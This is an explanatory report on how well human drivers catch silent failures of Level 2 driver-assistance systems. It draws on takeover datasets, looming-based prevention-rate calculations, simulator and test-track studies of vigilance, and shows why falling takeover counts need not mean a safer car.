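### Takeovers in ordinary traffic

Wang and Zhou studied takeovers outside experiments. Their full dataset, ADAS-TO, has 16,446 clips from 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before and after the system disengages. The recording equipment was based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and either controlled the car itself or logged what the factory system was doing. Many of the recordings came from volunteers in the openpilot community, who probably know and care more about such systems than the average owner.

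Wang and Zhou compared the time of the driver's first braking or steering input with the time of disengagement in the 6,206 takeovers they analysed in detail. The driver acted first in 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, by a median of 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake usually switches the system off, so the driver's action probably caused many of these disengagements. The percentage therefore does not show how often drivers noticed a problem before the system detected it.

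In takeovers with braking, average time to collision continued to fall after disengagement and reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds later. A driver's reaction time starts when the problem becomes perceptible, and the clips don't mark that moment. The 1.2 seconds doesn't measure reaction time because it starts at disengagement, when most of these drivers had already begun to respond.

The end point is wrong too, because time to collision can continue to fall after a driver has reacted. If s is the gap to the car ahead, c the closing speed and b how much harder the driver's car is slowing than the one ahead, then time to collision is s/c and its rate of change is

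−1 + sb/c²

Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, can keep falling after a driver starts braking. It rises only once the driver is slowing harder than the vehicle ahead by more than the closing speed squared divided by the gap. Suppose a car is closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 40 metres ahead, and its driver immediately starts slowing 2 metres per second squared harder than that vehicle. The car avoids a crash with 15 metres to spare, but time to collision drops from 4 seconds to about 3.9 before it starts to rise. It reaches that minimum 1.1 seconds after braking begins, and none of that delay is reaction time.

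The 1.2 seconds is also the low point of a curve averaged over many takeovers. The minimum may have come earlier or much later in individual takeovers, and the average of those times could be quite different. Wang and Zhou warn against treating the figure as a reaction time. They give the same warning about the 0.34-second delay in the model they fitted to drivers' braking, because it also includes the vehicle's response and the processing of its signals.

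The recordings do show how long the danger can last after a driver has begun to respond. When the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement, the conflict took a median of about 2.1 seconds to resolve. A conflict counted as resolved when the car stopped closing or time to collision returned to its earlier level. About a quarter of these conflicts were still unresolved after 5 seconds. In 323 more serious cases, reviewers saw the car rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. Time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover in 40 percent of those cases.

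About 30 percent of those rapid approaches may include silent failures. The vehicle ahead was clearly visible in the video, but in the car's recorded data it was missing, appeared late or didn't match the video. Wang and Zhou cannot tell whether a sensor, the tracking software or the recording was at fault.

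## How does the chance of a timely intervention fall as thresholds and delays rise?

Noticing a failure late and reacting to it slowly both reduce the distance left for stopping. Their combined effect is easiest to calculate when a car fails to brake for a stationary vehicle.

### The longest delay that still lets the driver stop

Suppose the driver notices the failure at distance d from the stationary vehicle. During the reaction delay the car covers v metres every second. Once the driver brakes, with deceleration a, the car needs another v²/2a metres to stop. Both distances have to fit into d, so

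longest delay = (d − v²/2a) / v

This is the earlier inequality, P + R + C < T, counted from the moment the failure becomes perceptible.

A car travelling at 33.5 metres per second (75 mph) and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 80 metres to stop. A driver with a perception threshold of 0.003 radians per second notices a stopped car 1.8 metres wide at 142 metres, according to the looming formula. That leaves 62 metres, which the driver's car covers in 1.84 seconds. A driver who takes longer than that to start braking will hit the stopped car.

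The prevention rate depends on how many drivers react within the limit. Suppose their delays follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.4. Half the delays then fall between about 1.1 and 2.0 seconds, but the distribution has a long tail of slow reactions, with one in twenty exceeding 2.9 seconds. A median of 1.5 seconds is reasonable for an alert but surprised driver, and probably too short for one who expects the car to brake.

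The following table is an illustration calculated from these assumptions, and its percentages do not come from observed drivers.

| Perception threshold (radians per second) | Distance at which the driver notices | Longest delay that allows a stop | Intervention rate | Prevention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 174 m | 2.79 s | over 99% | 94% |
| 0.003 | 142 m | 1.84 s | over 99% | 69% |
| 0.004 | 123 m | 1.27 s | 99% | 34% |
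| 0.005 | 110 m | 0.89 s | 97% | 9% |
| 0.006 | 100 m | 0.60 s | 96% | 1% |

The calculation assumes that drivers have their eyes on the road, brake at full force immediately and do not steer around the stationary vehicle. It also assumes that the stationary vehicle is in plain view throughout and that the car has no automatic emergency braking (AEB).

### Why the fall is so steep

Tripling the threshold from 0.002 to 0.006 shortens the distance at which the driver notices by 42 percent. Because the car needs the same 80 metres to stop in every row, the time available for reacting shrinks by nearly four fifths. Nine out of ten delays lie between 0.8 and 2.9 seconds. The available time falls from near the top of that range to below the bottom of it, so almost every driver goes from being fast enough to being too slow. With a threshold above about 0.0094, even a driver who braked instantly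 would hit the vehicle.

Longer delays have a similar effect. If the median delay rises from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds and the threshold stays at 0.003, the prevention rate drops from 69 to 22 percent. In this example, raising the threshold from 0.003 to 0.004 leaves the driver 19 metres less room, as would an extra 0.57 seconds of delay.

The assumed braking rate matters nearly as much. At a threshold of 0.003, the prevention rate would be 81 percent if drivers braked at 8 metres per second squared and 46 percent if they braked at 6. Braking rates taken from simulators may be too favourable, because drivers usually brake harder and more abruptly there than on real roads, according to *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations*.

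The prevention rate would probably fall less steeply among real drivers than in the table. They don't all share one threshold, and if they were spread evenly over the five in the table, the overall prevention rate would be 42 percent. Drivers also tend to react faster when they have less time. In the takeover studies described earlier, the delay grew by about 0.27 seconds for each extra second available. If we apply that figure here and keep the median delay at 1.5 seconds for a threshold of 0.003, the prevention rate falls from 94 to 88 percent at a threshold of 0.002 and rises from 1 to 5 percent at 0.006. Reacting faster under time pressure therefore helps a little, but far too little to make up for noticing late.

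### How fast are the drivers in regulations?

Regulators also have model drivers. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes one based on UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping. This model driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared, with a limit on how quickly braking can build up.

In the example above, this model driver would need about 127 metres to stop after noticing the stationary car. It would stop with 15 metres to spare at a threshold of 0.003 and crash at 0.004. It brakes less hard than the drivers in the table but makes up for this by reacting in 0.75 seconds, and only about 4 percent of the assumed delays are that short.

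Another model driver based on the same regulation, described in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), is quicker still. It brakes 0.35 seconds after time to collision falls below a speed-dependent limit. A different model in the same work brakes as soon as the car is closer than the safe distance both lengthwise and sideways. Software can calculate these quantities exactly, but a human supervisor has to notice that something is wrong. These models are useful standards for automated systems, but they would give far too high a prevention rate for human supervisors.

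### Braking too late

The two right-hand columns of the table differ most in the last row, where 96 percent of drivers brake before the impact but only 1 percent avoid it. A driver with a threshold of 0.006 notices the stationary car 3 seconds before reaching it. Most people can start braking within 3 seconds, but their own car needs 2.4 seconds' worth of road to stop, so they would have to start within 0.6 seconds to avoid the crash. The intervention and prevention rates therefore differ most when the failure leaves little more time than the car needs to stop.

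Late braking can still make a crash much less severe. With a threshold of 0.003, the speed at impact depends on the delay as follows.

| Reaction delay | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.5 s | Stops 11 m short |
| 2.0 s | Hits at 8.7 m/s (31 km/h) |
| 2.5 s | Hits at 17.6 m/s (63 km/h) |
| 3.0 s | Hits at 23.3 m/s (84 km/h) |

A driver who brakes just 0.16 seconds too late to avoid a crash hits the vehicle at 31 km/h. A braking car loses more speed per metre as it slows, so it loses about 30 km/h in the last 5 metres before it stops. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to brake has still removed nearly three quarters of the car's kinetic energy by the time of the crash. In the prevention rate, this driver counts as a failure, just like one who never brakes.

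The table assumes that the driver brakes fully at once. Wang and Zhou note that on real roads, the driver's first action counts as an intervention even though it may come before the harder braking that the situation needs.

### People facing silent failures

Experiments with people also show that success falls sharply when drivers lose a little time. In their simulation of steering failures, Mole and colleagues varied how much time drivers lost. They did not vary the perception threshold, but raising it can be expected to have a similar effect.

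Mole and colleagues counted a simulated takeover as a failure if it came less than 0.5 seconds before the car would have crossed the road's edge. They chose this cutoff because the latest takeover that kept a participant's car on the road came with 0.46 seconds left, and on five occasions a driver took over with more time than that but still left the road.

The formula for the average driver explains why one extra second of delay pushed failures above 75 percent on both example bends. On the motorway bend, where the car would leave its lane in 2.7 seconds, the average driver takes over with 1.3 seconds left. An extra second of delay cuts that to 0.3 seconds, which is too little. On the rural bend, the average driver has only 0.9 seconds left, so with the extra second, the car crosses the line before the driver takes over.

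Drivers are more likely to take over in time when a failure develops more slowly. When the car would take more than 4 seconds to leave the lane, the model predicts that about 0.5 percent of takeovers come too late, or 1.5 percent if the driver is also doing the listening task.

*Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) used data from a driving simulator to fit a model in which drivers intervene once accumulated evidence reaches a perception threshold. Its estimates of the threshold and of the speed at which evidence builds up rose together. Drivers who gather evidence quickly may wait for more of it. But the pattern could also arise because takeover times depend mainly on the ratio between the two, so doubling both barely changes when the driver intervenes. Intervention rates from a simulation that raises the threshold are therefore hard to interpret unless the simulation also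 fixes how quickly the driver gathers evidence.

*Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022) reports a simulator experiment in which the automation silently lost track of the vehicle it was following and pressed the accelerator. Drivers had to brake to avoid a crash, and 5 of the 24 participants collided. The other 19, or 79 percent, did not, though with so few people the true rate of prevention could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 93 percent.

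### Simulated drivers supervising openpilot

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested much longer delays than would be safe with real people. They connected openpilot, the driver-assistance software used in many of Wang and Zhou's recordings, to a driving simulator and a simulated driver. The car cruised at 50 mph and approached slower traffic from a starting distance of 60 or 230 metres.

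Chen and colleagues tested six traffic situations. In four, the car ahead kept a steady speed, sped up, slowed down or suddenly braked to a stop. In the other two, a vehicle cut in from the next lane, or the nearer of two vehicles ahead moved out of the way. They introduced an error in the perceived distance to the car ahead, the perceived curvature of the road, or both. They ran each combination of fault, situation and starting distance ten times, for 360 runs in total. When nobody intervened, every run ended with the car hitting another vehicle or leaving its lane.

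Some of those accidents would probably have happened anyway. In 120 runs without any fault, openpilot had 12 accidents, 10 of them when the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop. A simulated driver who failed in that situation may have faced a problem that was already difficult before the fault made it worse.

The simulated driver follows fixed rules. It brakes hard after a forward-collision warning, or if the car accelerates unexpectedly, exceeds the speed limit by more than 10 percent or comes within about a car's length of the vehicle ahead. It also brakes if another vehicle starts to cut in. It steers back to the middle of the lane after a lane-departure warning or when the car is less than 0.5 metres from a lane line. Each response begins after a fixed delay, normally 2.5 seconds. Some of these triggers are warnings, so not all the failures were silent in the sense used here.

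Several of the rules trigger very late. A car closing on the vehicle ahead at 20 mph covers 5 metres, about a car's length, in less than 0.6 seconds, so a driver who waits until the gap is that small will crash even with a delay of only one second. An attentive person would notice much sooner, because at that closing speed looming reaches 0.003 radians per second at 73 metres, about 8 seconds before impact. The lane rule also triggers late, since a car drifting at 0.4 metres per second covers the last 0.5 metres in 1.25 seconds.

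### What happened when the delay changed

Chen and colleagues repeated the 360 runs at six different delays, with the driver as the only safety system. Each percentage below is the prevention rate for one type of fault, nominally from 120 runs.

| Reaction delay | Curvature faults | Distance faults | Both faults together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 77.5% | 53.3% | 70.8% |
| 1.5 s | 55.8% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
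| 2.0 s | 58.1% | 55.0% | 68.3% |
| 2.5 s | 48.3% | 40.0% | 69.2% |
| 3.0 s | 52.5% | 43.3% | 60.8% |
| 3.5 s | 40.0% | 41.7% | 53.3% |

Longer delays generally led to fewer successes, but none of the three columns falls steadily. For example, the rate for curvature faults rises from 48.3 to 52.5 percent when the delay increases from 2.5 to 3.0 seconds. Reacting later is unlikely to improve a driver's steering, and chance could explain the rise. Even if the 120 runs were independent, chance alone could move a rate near 50 percent by about 9 points in either direction. The real uncertainty may be larger, because the runs are 12 set-ups repeated ten times each, and repeats of the same set-up may tend to end the same way.

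The drop for curvature faults, from 77.5 to 40 percent, is too large to be explained by noise of that size. More than half of it comes between delays of 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, which suggests that many of these failures leave just enough time for a very quick driver. For distance faults, the rate falls more in a single step, from around 54 percent at delays up to 2 seconds to around 42 percent from 2.5 seconds onward.

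Even drivers who react after one second prevent only about half of the crashes from distance faults. This is probably because the triggers come so late. A faster reaction helps little if the car is already a few metres from impact when the driver starts to react. Chen and colleagues also found that openpilot could stop detecting the vehicle ahead at very short range, such as 2 metres, and then accelerate. "Unexpected acceleration" is an obvious cue for the driver, but it comes far too late.

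Oddly, the driver generally did better with both faults together than with either one alone. Two errors may give the driver more chances to notice that something is wrong. The result may also be specific to these rules and situations.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules and thresholds may not represent how people behave in an emergency. Every simulated driver in a given set of runs has the same delay, while real delays vary between drivers and from moment to moment. A real group of drivers with an average delay of 2.5 seconds would include some who react in one second and some who never react.

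### How often the simulated driver acted

Chen and colleagues also recorded how often the simulated driver braked or steered, including when it acted too late. With the standard delay of 2.5 seconds and a distance fault, the driver braked in 66 percent of runs and steered in 3 percent, but prevented only 40 percent of the accidents. So in at least a quarter of these runs, the driver braked but the car still crashed.

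In about a third of the runs, the driver did not brake at all. A response was probably still triggered, because a car must come within a car's length of the vehicle ahead before hitting it, and that is one of the triggers. Most of these cars presumably crashed before the 2.5 seconds were over. For curvature faults, the driver braked in 30 percent of runs and steered in 42 percent, and prevented 48 percent of the accidents.

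The published outcomes for this driver and distance faults contain an error, because they add up to only 92 percent of runs: 51.17 percent forward collisions, 0.83 percent lane departures or side collisions, and 40 percent prevented accidents. The forward collision figure may be a misprint for 59.17 percent, which would bring the total to 100 percent and corresponds to a whole number of runs, 71 of 120. The 40 percent is probably right, because it appears again in the results for different delays.

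### Emergency braking with and without its own sensor

AEB can brake without waiting for a person to react. Chen and colleagues found that AEB with an independent source of data prevented every accident caused by a distance fault, even without a driver. When it used the same faulty distance as the rest of the system, it prevented only 19 percent, because AEB then calculates the wrong time to collision and may brake late or not at all. They also note that some cars switch AEB off while the driver-assistance system is on.

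The perfect score depends partly on how early the simulated AEB acts. It starts braking at 90 percent of full force when time to collision falls below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. At 50 mph, that is 5.9 seconds before impact. A car closing at 20 mph on a vehicle moving at a steady speed could avoid a crash by braking at 7 metres per second squared as late as 0.6 seconds before impact. Braking so early makes crashes easier to prevent, but on a real road it could also mean a lot of unnecessary braking, which the prevention rate does not count.

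With curvature faults, an independent sensor raised the share of accidents that AEB prevented only from 40 to 41 percent. AEB cannot steer, but Chen and colleagues explain that it still prevented accidents because the car often accelerated towards the vehicle ahead, which triggered the brakes and stopped the car before it left the lane.

With both faults together, the driver alone prevented 69 percent of accidents, but the driver combined with AEB and a safety check prevented only 50 to 52 percent. The safety check blocks commands for excessive acceleration or braking. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to AEB, which had priority over the driver's actions and is worse at preventing lane departures. However, the driver and the safety check without AEB prevented just 38 percent. Adding AEB to that pair improved the result, so the comparison doesn't establish that AEB interfered with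 the driver.

The combination of driver, safety check and AEB using faulty data worked less well on slippery roads. Halving the friction made little difference, but cutting it by three quarters, roughly as on ice, lowered the prevention rate from 47 to 18 percent for curvature faults and from 51 to 43 percent for distance faults. The same loss of grip would be much worse for a driver approaching the stationary car at 75 mph. If braking fell to a quarter of 7 metres per second squared, the car would need about 320 metres to stop, so a driver who noticed the stationary car at 142 metres would crash however quickly they reacted.

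## Do drivers notice less when the car does the driving?

The calculations in the previous section assumed that a driver's threshold and delay don't depend on the car, but automation may well change both. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers who automate routine work leave the operator to watch for rare failures and handle them with little recent practice. As the automation improves, the operator has less to do, but the remaining job gets harder.

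### Four ways to notice or respond late

People who watch for something rare tend to get worse at spotting it as time passes. This loss of vigilance effectively raises their perception threshold. After half an hour of uneventful supervision, a driver may still be looking at the road but need a bigger cue, or a longer look, to realise that the gap ahead is closing.

Drivers can also look away for longer when the car is steering, because usually nothing goes wrong. In the earlier example of a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 75 mph, a driver with a threshold of 0.003 radians per second had 1.84 seconds to start braking. Suppose the driver is looking at a phone when looming reaches that threshold and doesn't look up for another second. Only 0.84 seconds are left, and with the same spread of reaction delays the prevention rate drops from 69 percent to about 7. (The larger image might speed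 up the reaction a little.)

Steering also gives drivers information. They feel the wheel's resistance and know how far they have turned it, so they can sense when the car does something else. A driver with their hands off the wheel has to rely on sight and the car's motion. This effect has less direct evidence than the others. All 15 drivers who had to steer for themselves in Pipkorn's experiment avoided the obstacle, but they also had no reason to expect the car to steer round it.

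Finally, a driver may see the obstacle clearly but wait for the car to deal with it. Trust in the car can also make drivers check less often, which researchers call complacency, so it may lead them to look away from the road for longer as well as intervene later.

### Hazards in simulators

The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, describes a simulator experiment in which drivers had to tell vehicles that had stopped safely from vehicles that had stopped dangerously. With a Level 2 system on, they got worse at this as the drive went on, and they increasingly reported hazards that weren't there. When they drove manually, such false alarms became less common over time. The decline with the system on is consistent with fading vigilance. If the drivers had only grown more cautious, they would have raised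 more false alarms but also caught more of the real hazards.

Drivers may not be aware of the change. In another simulator experiment in the review, people rated their alertness the same with and without the system. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study by psychologists at Macquarie University in Sydney, in which participants covered about six kilometres in a simulator. Those in the automated car even rated their awareness of the situation higher than those who were driving, but they travelled further before reacting to hazards. This was true both of hazards they could anticipate, such as a vehicle with its indicator on, and of surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

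One plausible explanation is that people judge their awareness by how easy the drive feels, and can't count what they missed. A driver who says they were paying attention may be sincere and still have been slow. Downes does not give the size of the delay, so the result can't be converted into a prevention rate. But even a small delay could matter. Ben Morrison, one of the researchers, points out that a pilot may have several minutes to diagnose a fault in an automated system, while a driver has seconds.

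### A second task during silent failures

*Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) measured how a second, non-driving-related task (NDRT) affects drivers when the automation fails. Thirty drivers in a University of Leeds simulator supervised a car on a motorway at 70 mph. On two drives of about 12 minutes each, they read out words that appeared on roadside signs, which kept them looking ahead. On one of the drives, they also played a touchscreen game that involved finding the upward-pointing arrow in one grid of 16 after another.

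The automation failed six times per drive. Each time, it switched off without a sound, and the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, just enough to start a slight drift. The dashboard display changed to show that the system was off.

Every driver took over after every failure. They took about 1.5 seconds on average without the arrows game and 2.2 seconds with it. (Louw and colleagues print these averages the other way round, apparently by mistake, since they report that the game slowed drivers down.) In 50 of 356 usable cases, the centre of the car strayed into the next lane before the driver switched the automation back on. The game was in use in 35 of those 50. In the ten seconds before a failure, about a third of drivers' fixations were on the road ahead with the game, compared with three quarters without it.

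Drivers responded sooner on bends, after 1.5 seconds compared with 2.4 on straights, but 32 of the 50 excursions happened on bends. The geometry suggests why. The bends had a radius of 1,000 metres. If a car at 70 mph stops turning and runs straight on, its distance from its proper path after t seconds is about

½ × (v²/r) × t² = 0.49t² metres

After 1.5 seconds, the car is 1.1 metres off its path and moving sideways at 1.5 metres per second. In a standard British motorway lane 3.65 metres wide, its centre crosses the line about 0.4 seconds later. The bend makes the failure easier to notice but leaves the driver less time to correct it.

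These drivers knew the system would fail, and it failed every one to three minutes. They took 2.2 seconds to respond to the first failure of its kind in a drive and 1.6 seconds to respond to the third, so they were learning what to look for. Louw and colleagues expect slower responses from drivers who aren't anticipating a failure. But the researchers had told participants that their main goal was to beat their score in the arrows game, and someone in a real car might stop playing sooner. The experiment also can't show how much losing the feel of the steering impairs drivers, because participants had their hands off the wheel on both drives.

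### The 106 drivers on the test track

The test-track crashes described earlier, in which 28 percent of drivers hit an obstacle in plain view, come from three experiments with 106 drivers. A team from Volvo Cars ran the experiments to find out whether reminders and instructions could keep people ready to intervene. In each, drivers supervised the car for half an hour before the vehicle in front swerved to reveal the balloon car or the bag of rubbish.

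The first experiment had 30 drivers and no reminders. The researchers told them that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it anyway. In this experiment the car braked by itself 2 seconds before it would have hit the obstacle, and only one driver had started to steer by then. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. All 30 had looked away from the road for more than 2 seconds at some point, and 11 had looked away for more than 8. In the longest such glance, a driver gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds.

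In the second experiment, the researchers gave the 16 drivers a short manual that stressed the driver's responsibility, and a dashboard message appeared whenever someone looked away for too long. This time, no one looked away for more than 8 seconds. But the average share of time drivers spent looking at the road rose only from 79 to 82 percent, so drivers can have a high average even if they sometimes look away for a very long time.

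The third experiment added a 30-minute lesson for its 60 drivers, usually some days before the drive. The lesson included a video of the car failing to detect an object in the road, and explained that the driver must then brake or steer. Half of these drivers also received reminders to hold the wheel, but the reminders did not reduce crashes.

In the second and third experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle. Five of the 16 drivers in the second experiment hit it, as did 16 of the 60 in the third. The reminders had worked as intended. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who received them looked at the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the first experiment. The five who crashed in the second experiment kept their eyes on the road throughout the last 5 seconds.

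The Volvo team therefore blamed a mismatch between what drivers expected of the car and what it would do. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, and the others at 3.8. Most who crashed in the third experiment said they realised too late that they had to act. One driver in the second experiment was about to steer round the bag but held back, thinking the car would do it.

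Expectation is probably the main reason, but the results don't rule out looking away as a contributing cause. In the third experiment, 6 of the 16 drivers who crashed had glanced away at least once in the last 5 seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who didn't crash. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 time in 100. However, people who trust the car may both look away more and wait longer to intervene, and an experiment that doesn't control trust can't separate the effects of the two.

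Drivers can also look at a hazard without noticing it. The obstacle was briefly visible on a bend, 14 seconds before the car reached it, before the vehicle ahead hid it again. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they hadn't noticed it before that vehicle swerved, although video showed them looking towards it. They may have looked without taking it in, or forgotten it. The researchers mention such explanations but think it more likely that drivers were paying attention and predicted wrongly.

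The setting may have raised the number of crashes. Two test leaders sat in the car, there was no other traffic, and the balloon car didn't look real. Some drivers who hit the bag said that hitting it in a controlled test probably wouldn't have been dangerous. A few may have trusted the experimenters as much as the car. The share of drivers who would crash on a public road may therefore differ from 28 percent.

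### Does one failure put drivers on their guard?

The 16 drivers in the second experiment had already seen the car make an error. Halfway through the drive, it drifted slowly into the next lane, and if the driver did nothing, it steered back after 8 to 18 seconds. Six drivers never intervened. Fifteen minutes later, 31 percent of the group hit the rubbish bag, no better than the 27 percent in the third experiment, where the car had made no earlier error. With only 16 people, a modest benefit from seeing the earlier error could easily go undetected.

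At Leeds, by contrast, drivers got faster from one failure to the next. But those failures were all alike and came minutes apart, whereas a driver whose car drifts out of its lane learns little about how it will handle a bag in the road. Whatever drivers learn from a failure may also fade quickly. In Japanese simulator experiments included in the Department for Transport's review, trust fell after a failure and then tended to recover once the system had run for a while without error.

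### Workload and attention on real roads

Studies on public roads are more reassuring. Researchers at the University of Utah, working with the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a road-safety charity, tested 48 people in each of four car models on motorways near Salt Lake City. They measured heart rate, brain activity and responses to a simple signal with the Level 2 system on and off. *Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) reports no meaningful difference in arousal or workload. If anything, drivers paid slightly more attention to driving when the system was on, though automation accounted for at most 2.7 percent of the variation in any measure.

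Most people in such studies are new to the technology, and its novelty might keep them alert. To check this, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) lent Level 2 cars to 30 people who had never used one and tested them before and after six to eight weeks of commuting (*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*). During the tests, a device on the forearm buzzed every 3 to 5 seconds and the driver pressed a button in response. People usually respond more slowly when they are busy with the road.

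| Road and mode | Average response, first session | Average response, after 6–8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight motorway, manual | 431 ms | 419 ms |
| Straight motorway, Level 2 | 476 ms | 439 ms |
| Winding motorway, manual | 435 ms | 434 ms |
| Winding motorway, Level 2 | 483 ms | 479 ms |

Drivers responded more slowly with the system on, which Strayer and colleagues take as a sign that the drivers were paying more attention to driving. On the straight road, the difference in response time shrank from 45 to 20 milliseconds over the weeks, so some of that extra attention seems to have worn off. On the winding road, the difference hardly changed.

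A slow response could also come from a drowsy driver. The Department for Transport cites studies linking slower responses in Level 2 cars to lower mental workload. Strayer's reading has some support, because drivers also responded more slowly on the more demanding road, but the brain recordings showed no effect of automation. The Utah results are better evidence against a large loss of attention than for a gain.

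These results are limited evidence about vigilance over a long drive. Each stretch of driving lasted around a quarter of an hour, judging by the number of buzzes, with a researcher in the car. Answering a buzzer every few seconds may itself keep a person alert. The drivers also faced no staged failures, so nobody measured whether they would have caught one in time.

### What changed over weeks of use

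Between the two sessions, cameras recorded the 30 drivers on their way to and from work. Drivers choose when to switch automation on, so a simple comparison with manual driving is misleading. These drivers used it less in bad weather, heavy traffic or roadworks, when they were probably also less inclined to pick up a phone. The Utah researchers therefore had each driver go without automation on one randomly chosen day a week.

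Drivers texted more with the system on than during manual stretches they had chosen themselves, but not significantly more than on days when they were assigned to drive manually. Visible signs of tiredness followed the same pattern. Texting and other side tasks increased over the weeks in both automated and manual driving, perhaps because drivers were getting used to the car and the cameras. Listening to the radio was the only individual side task that was more common with automation than on the assigned manual days.

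Drivers showed some signs of more relaxed supervision. Those who received system warnings, usually for putting too little pressure on the steering wheel, received them more often over time. In surveys, drivers also said they had grown more comfortable letting their minds wander. They were still selective about where they used the system, and they knew they were on camera.

Other road studies are harder to interpret when they let drivers choose when to use automation instead of assigning manual days. The Department for Transport cites one in which experienced users were nearly twice as likely to do something else while the system was on as when driving manually. Strayer and colleagues noted in earlier work that this study matched the driver and the weather but not the driver's reasons for switching the system on. Some of the difference may come from drivers using automation on easier stretches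 of road.

When experienced Tesla drivers switched on Autopilot, their gaze immediately moved down and towards the centre screen. The road had hardly changed, so it is hard to attribute the shift to road conditions. In a different American study, Tesla owners kept their eyes on the road 89 percent of the time with Autopilot on. That is encouraging, but the figure doesn't show whether they spent the other 6.6 seconds of each minute on a dozen quick looks at the mirrors or one long look at a phone.

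### Where the 59 studies agree

The Department for Transport review included 30 studies in real cars and 21 in simulators. Only one study was done in the United Kingdom. The following table compares driving with a Level 2 system and driving manually.

| What researchers measured | Result with Level 2 | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the road | Lower | Some users still watched the road most of the time |
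| Awareness of hazards and traffic | Lower | The detailed examples come from simulators |
| Vigilance during a drive | Declines more | Drivers' own ratings of alertness did not change |
| Sleepiness | Often higher | Mainly at night in a Swedish motorway study, and no difference in a study of short drives |
| Engagement in driving | Same or lower | The studies that found no drop used newcomers on real roads |
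| Workload | Mostly the same | A few studies found it higher, and a few lower |

The evidence is most consistent on where people look. Studies in simulators and on roads generally find that drivers look away from the road more when the car is driving, enough to delay their response to some failures. The evidence is least consistent on workload, and all the studies that found no difference in workload took place on real roads. People may concentrate harder where a mistake could injure them. If so, simulators exaggerate the problem, though drivers in the road studies rarely faced the kind of failure that simulators can stage.

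A driver with a normal workload can still miss a failure. Heart rate and brain activity may show that a driver is awake and busy, but not whether the driver expects the car to brake for a stationary vehicle ahead.

Experience can raise or lower drivers' expectations of a system. Most studies in the review found that people trusted a system more the longer they used it. In one, however, people became less confident after a drive on real roads that the car could cope with rain, darkness or a deer crossing the road, although they hadn't met all of those situations on the drive. Seeing the car's limits in ordinary driving had apparently made them more realistic about how it would handle other situations. On the Volvo track, all but the 16 drivers whose car had drifted out of its lane had seen it drive almost perfectly until the obstacle appeared, so they had no chance to learn its limits beforehand.

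## Does a falling number of takeovers mean the car is safer?

When drivers take control less often after a software update, it is tempting to conclude that the car has become safer. That may be right, but drivers also take over less often when they stop noticing failures. Takeovers per distance depend on both, and on how often drivers take control for comfort or convenience:

takeovers per distance = failures per distance × intervention rate + other takeovers per distance

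The failures that nobody catches are

uncaught failures per distance = failures per distance × (1 − intervention rate)

The examples below assume that every intervention comes in time, so the intervention rate equals the prevention rate. Late interventions would make all the results worse.

### Two ways to halve the takeovers

Suppose a system fails 10 times per 1,000 miles and its drivers catch 90 percent of the failures. Leaving other takeovers aside, the number of takeovers can fall by half because the system fails only 5 times per 1,000 miles, or because it fails as often as before and drivers catch only 45 percent of the failures.

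| | Failures per 1,000 miles | Intervention rate | Takeovers | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| System fails half as often | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Drivers catch half as many failures | 10 | 45% | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Someone who counted only takeovers could not tell the last two rows apart, although one has eleven times as many uncaught failures as the other. A real update could easily change both the number of failures and the share that drivers catch. If failures fell from 10 to 6 and drivers caught 75 percent of them, there would again be 4.5 takeovers. The system would have 40 percent fewer failures, but uncaught failures would rise from 1 to 1.5.

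Takeovers for other reasons make the total even harder to interpret. If drivers also take over 50 times per 1,000 miles for comfort or convenience, the total falls only from 59 to 54.5 in either case, and a slight change in how often drivers pass other cars could hide that drop.

### When a more reliable system leaves more failures uncaught

How often a system fails can affect what share of its failures the driver catches. Suppose a system fails once every 100 miles, and its driver, who has to step in often, misses only 1 failure in 1,000. That makes one uncaught failure per 100,000 miles. A later version fails once every 10,000 miles, but the driver has grown used to it working and misses 1 failure in 5. That makes one uncaught failure per 50,000 miles, twice the earlier rate, even though the system fails a hundredth as often.

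The more reliable system is still safer if the share of failures the driver misses grows by a smaller factor than the failure rate falls. Here failures became 100 times rarer, so the two versions are equally safe if the later version's driver misses 1 in 10. If the driver misses 1 in 20, the later version has one uncaught failure per 200,000 miles, half the original's rate. A system that fails less than once per 100,000 miles is safer than the original even if its driver is asleep. The danger is therefore greatest when failures are too rare to keep drivers alert but still common enough that drivers need to catch them.

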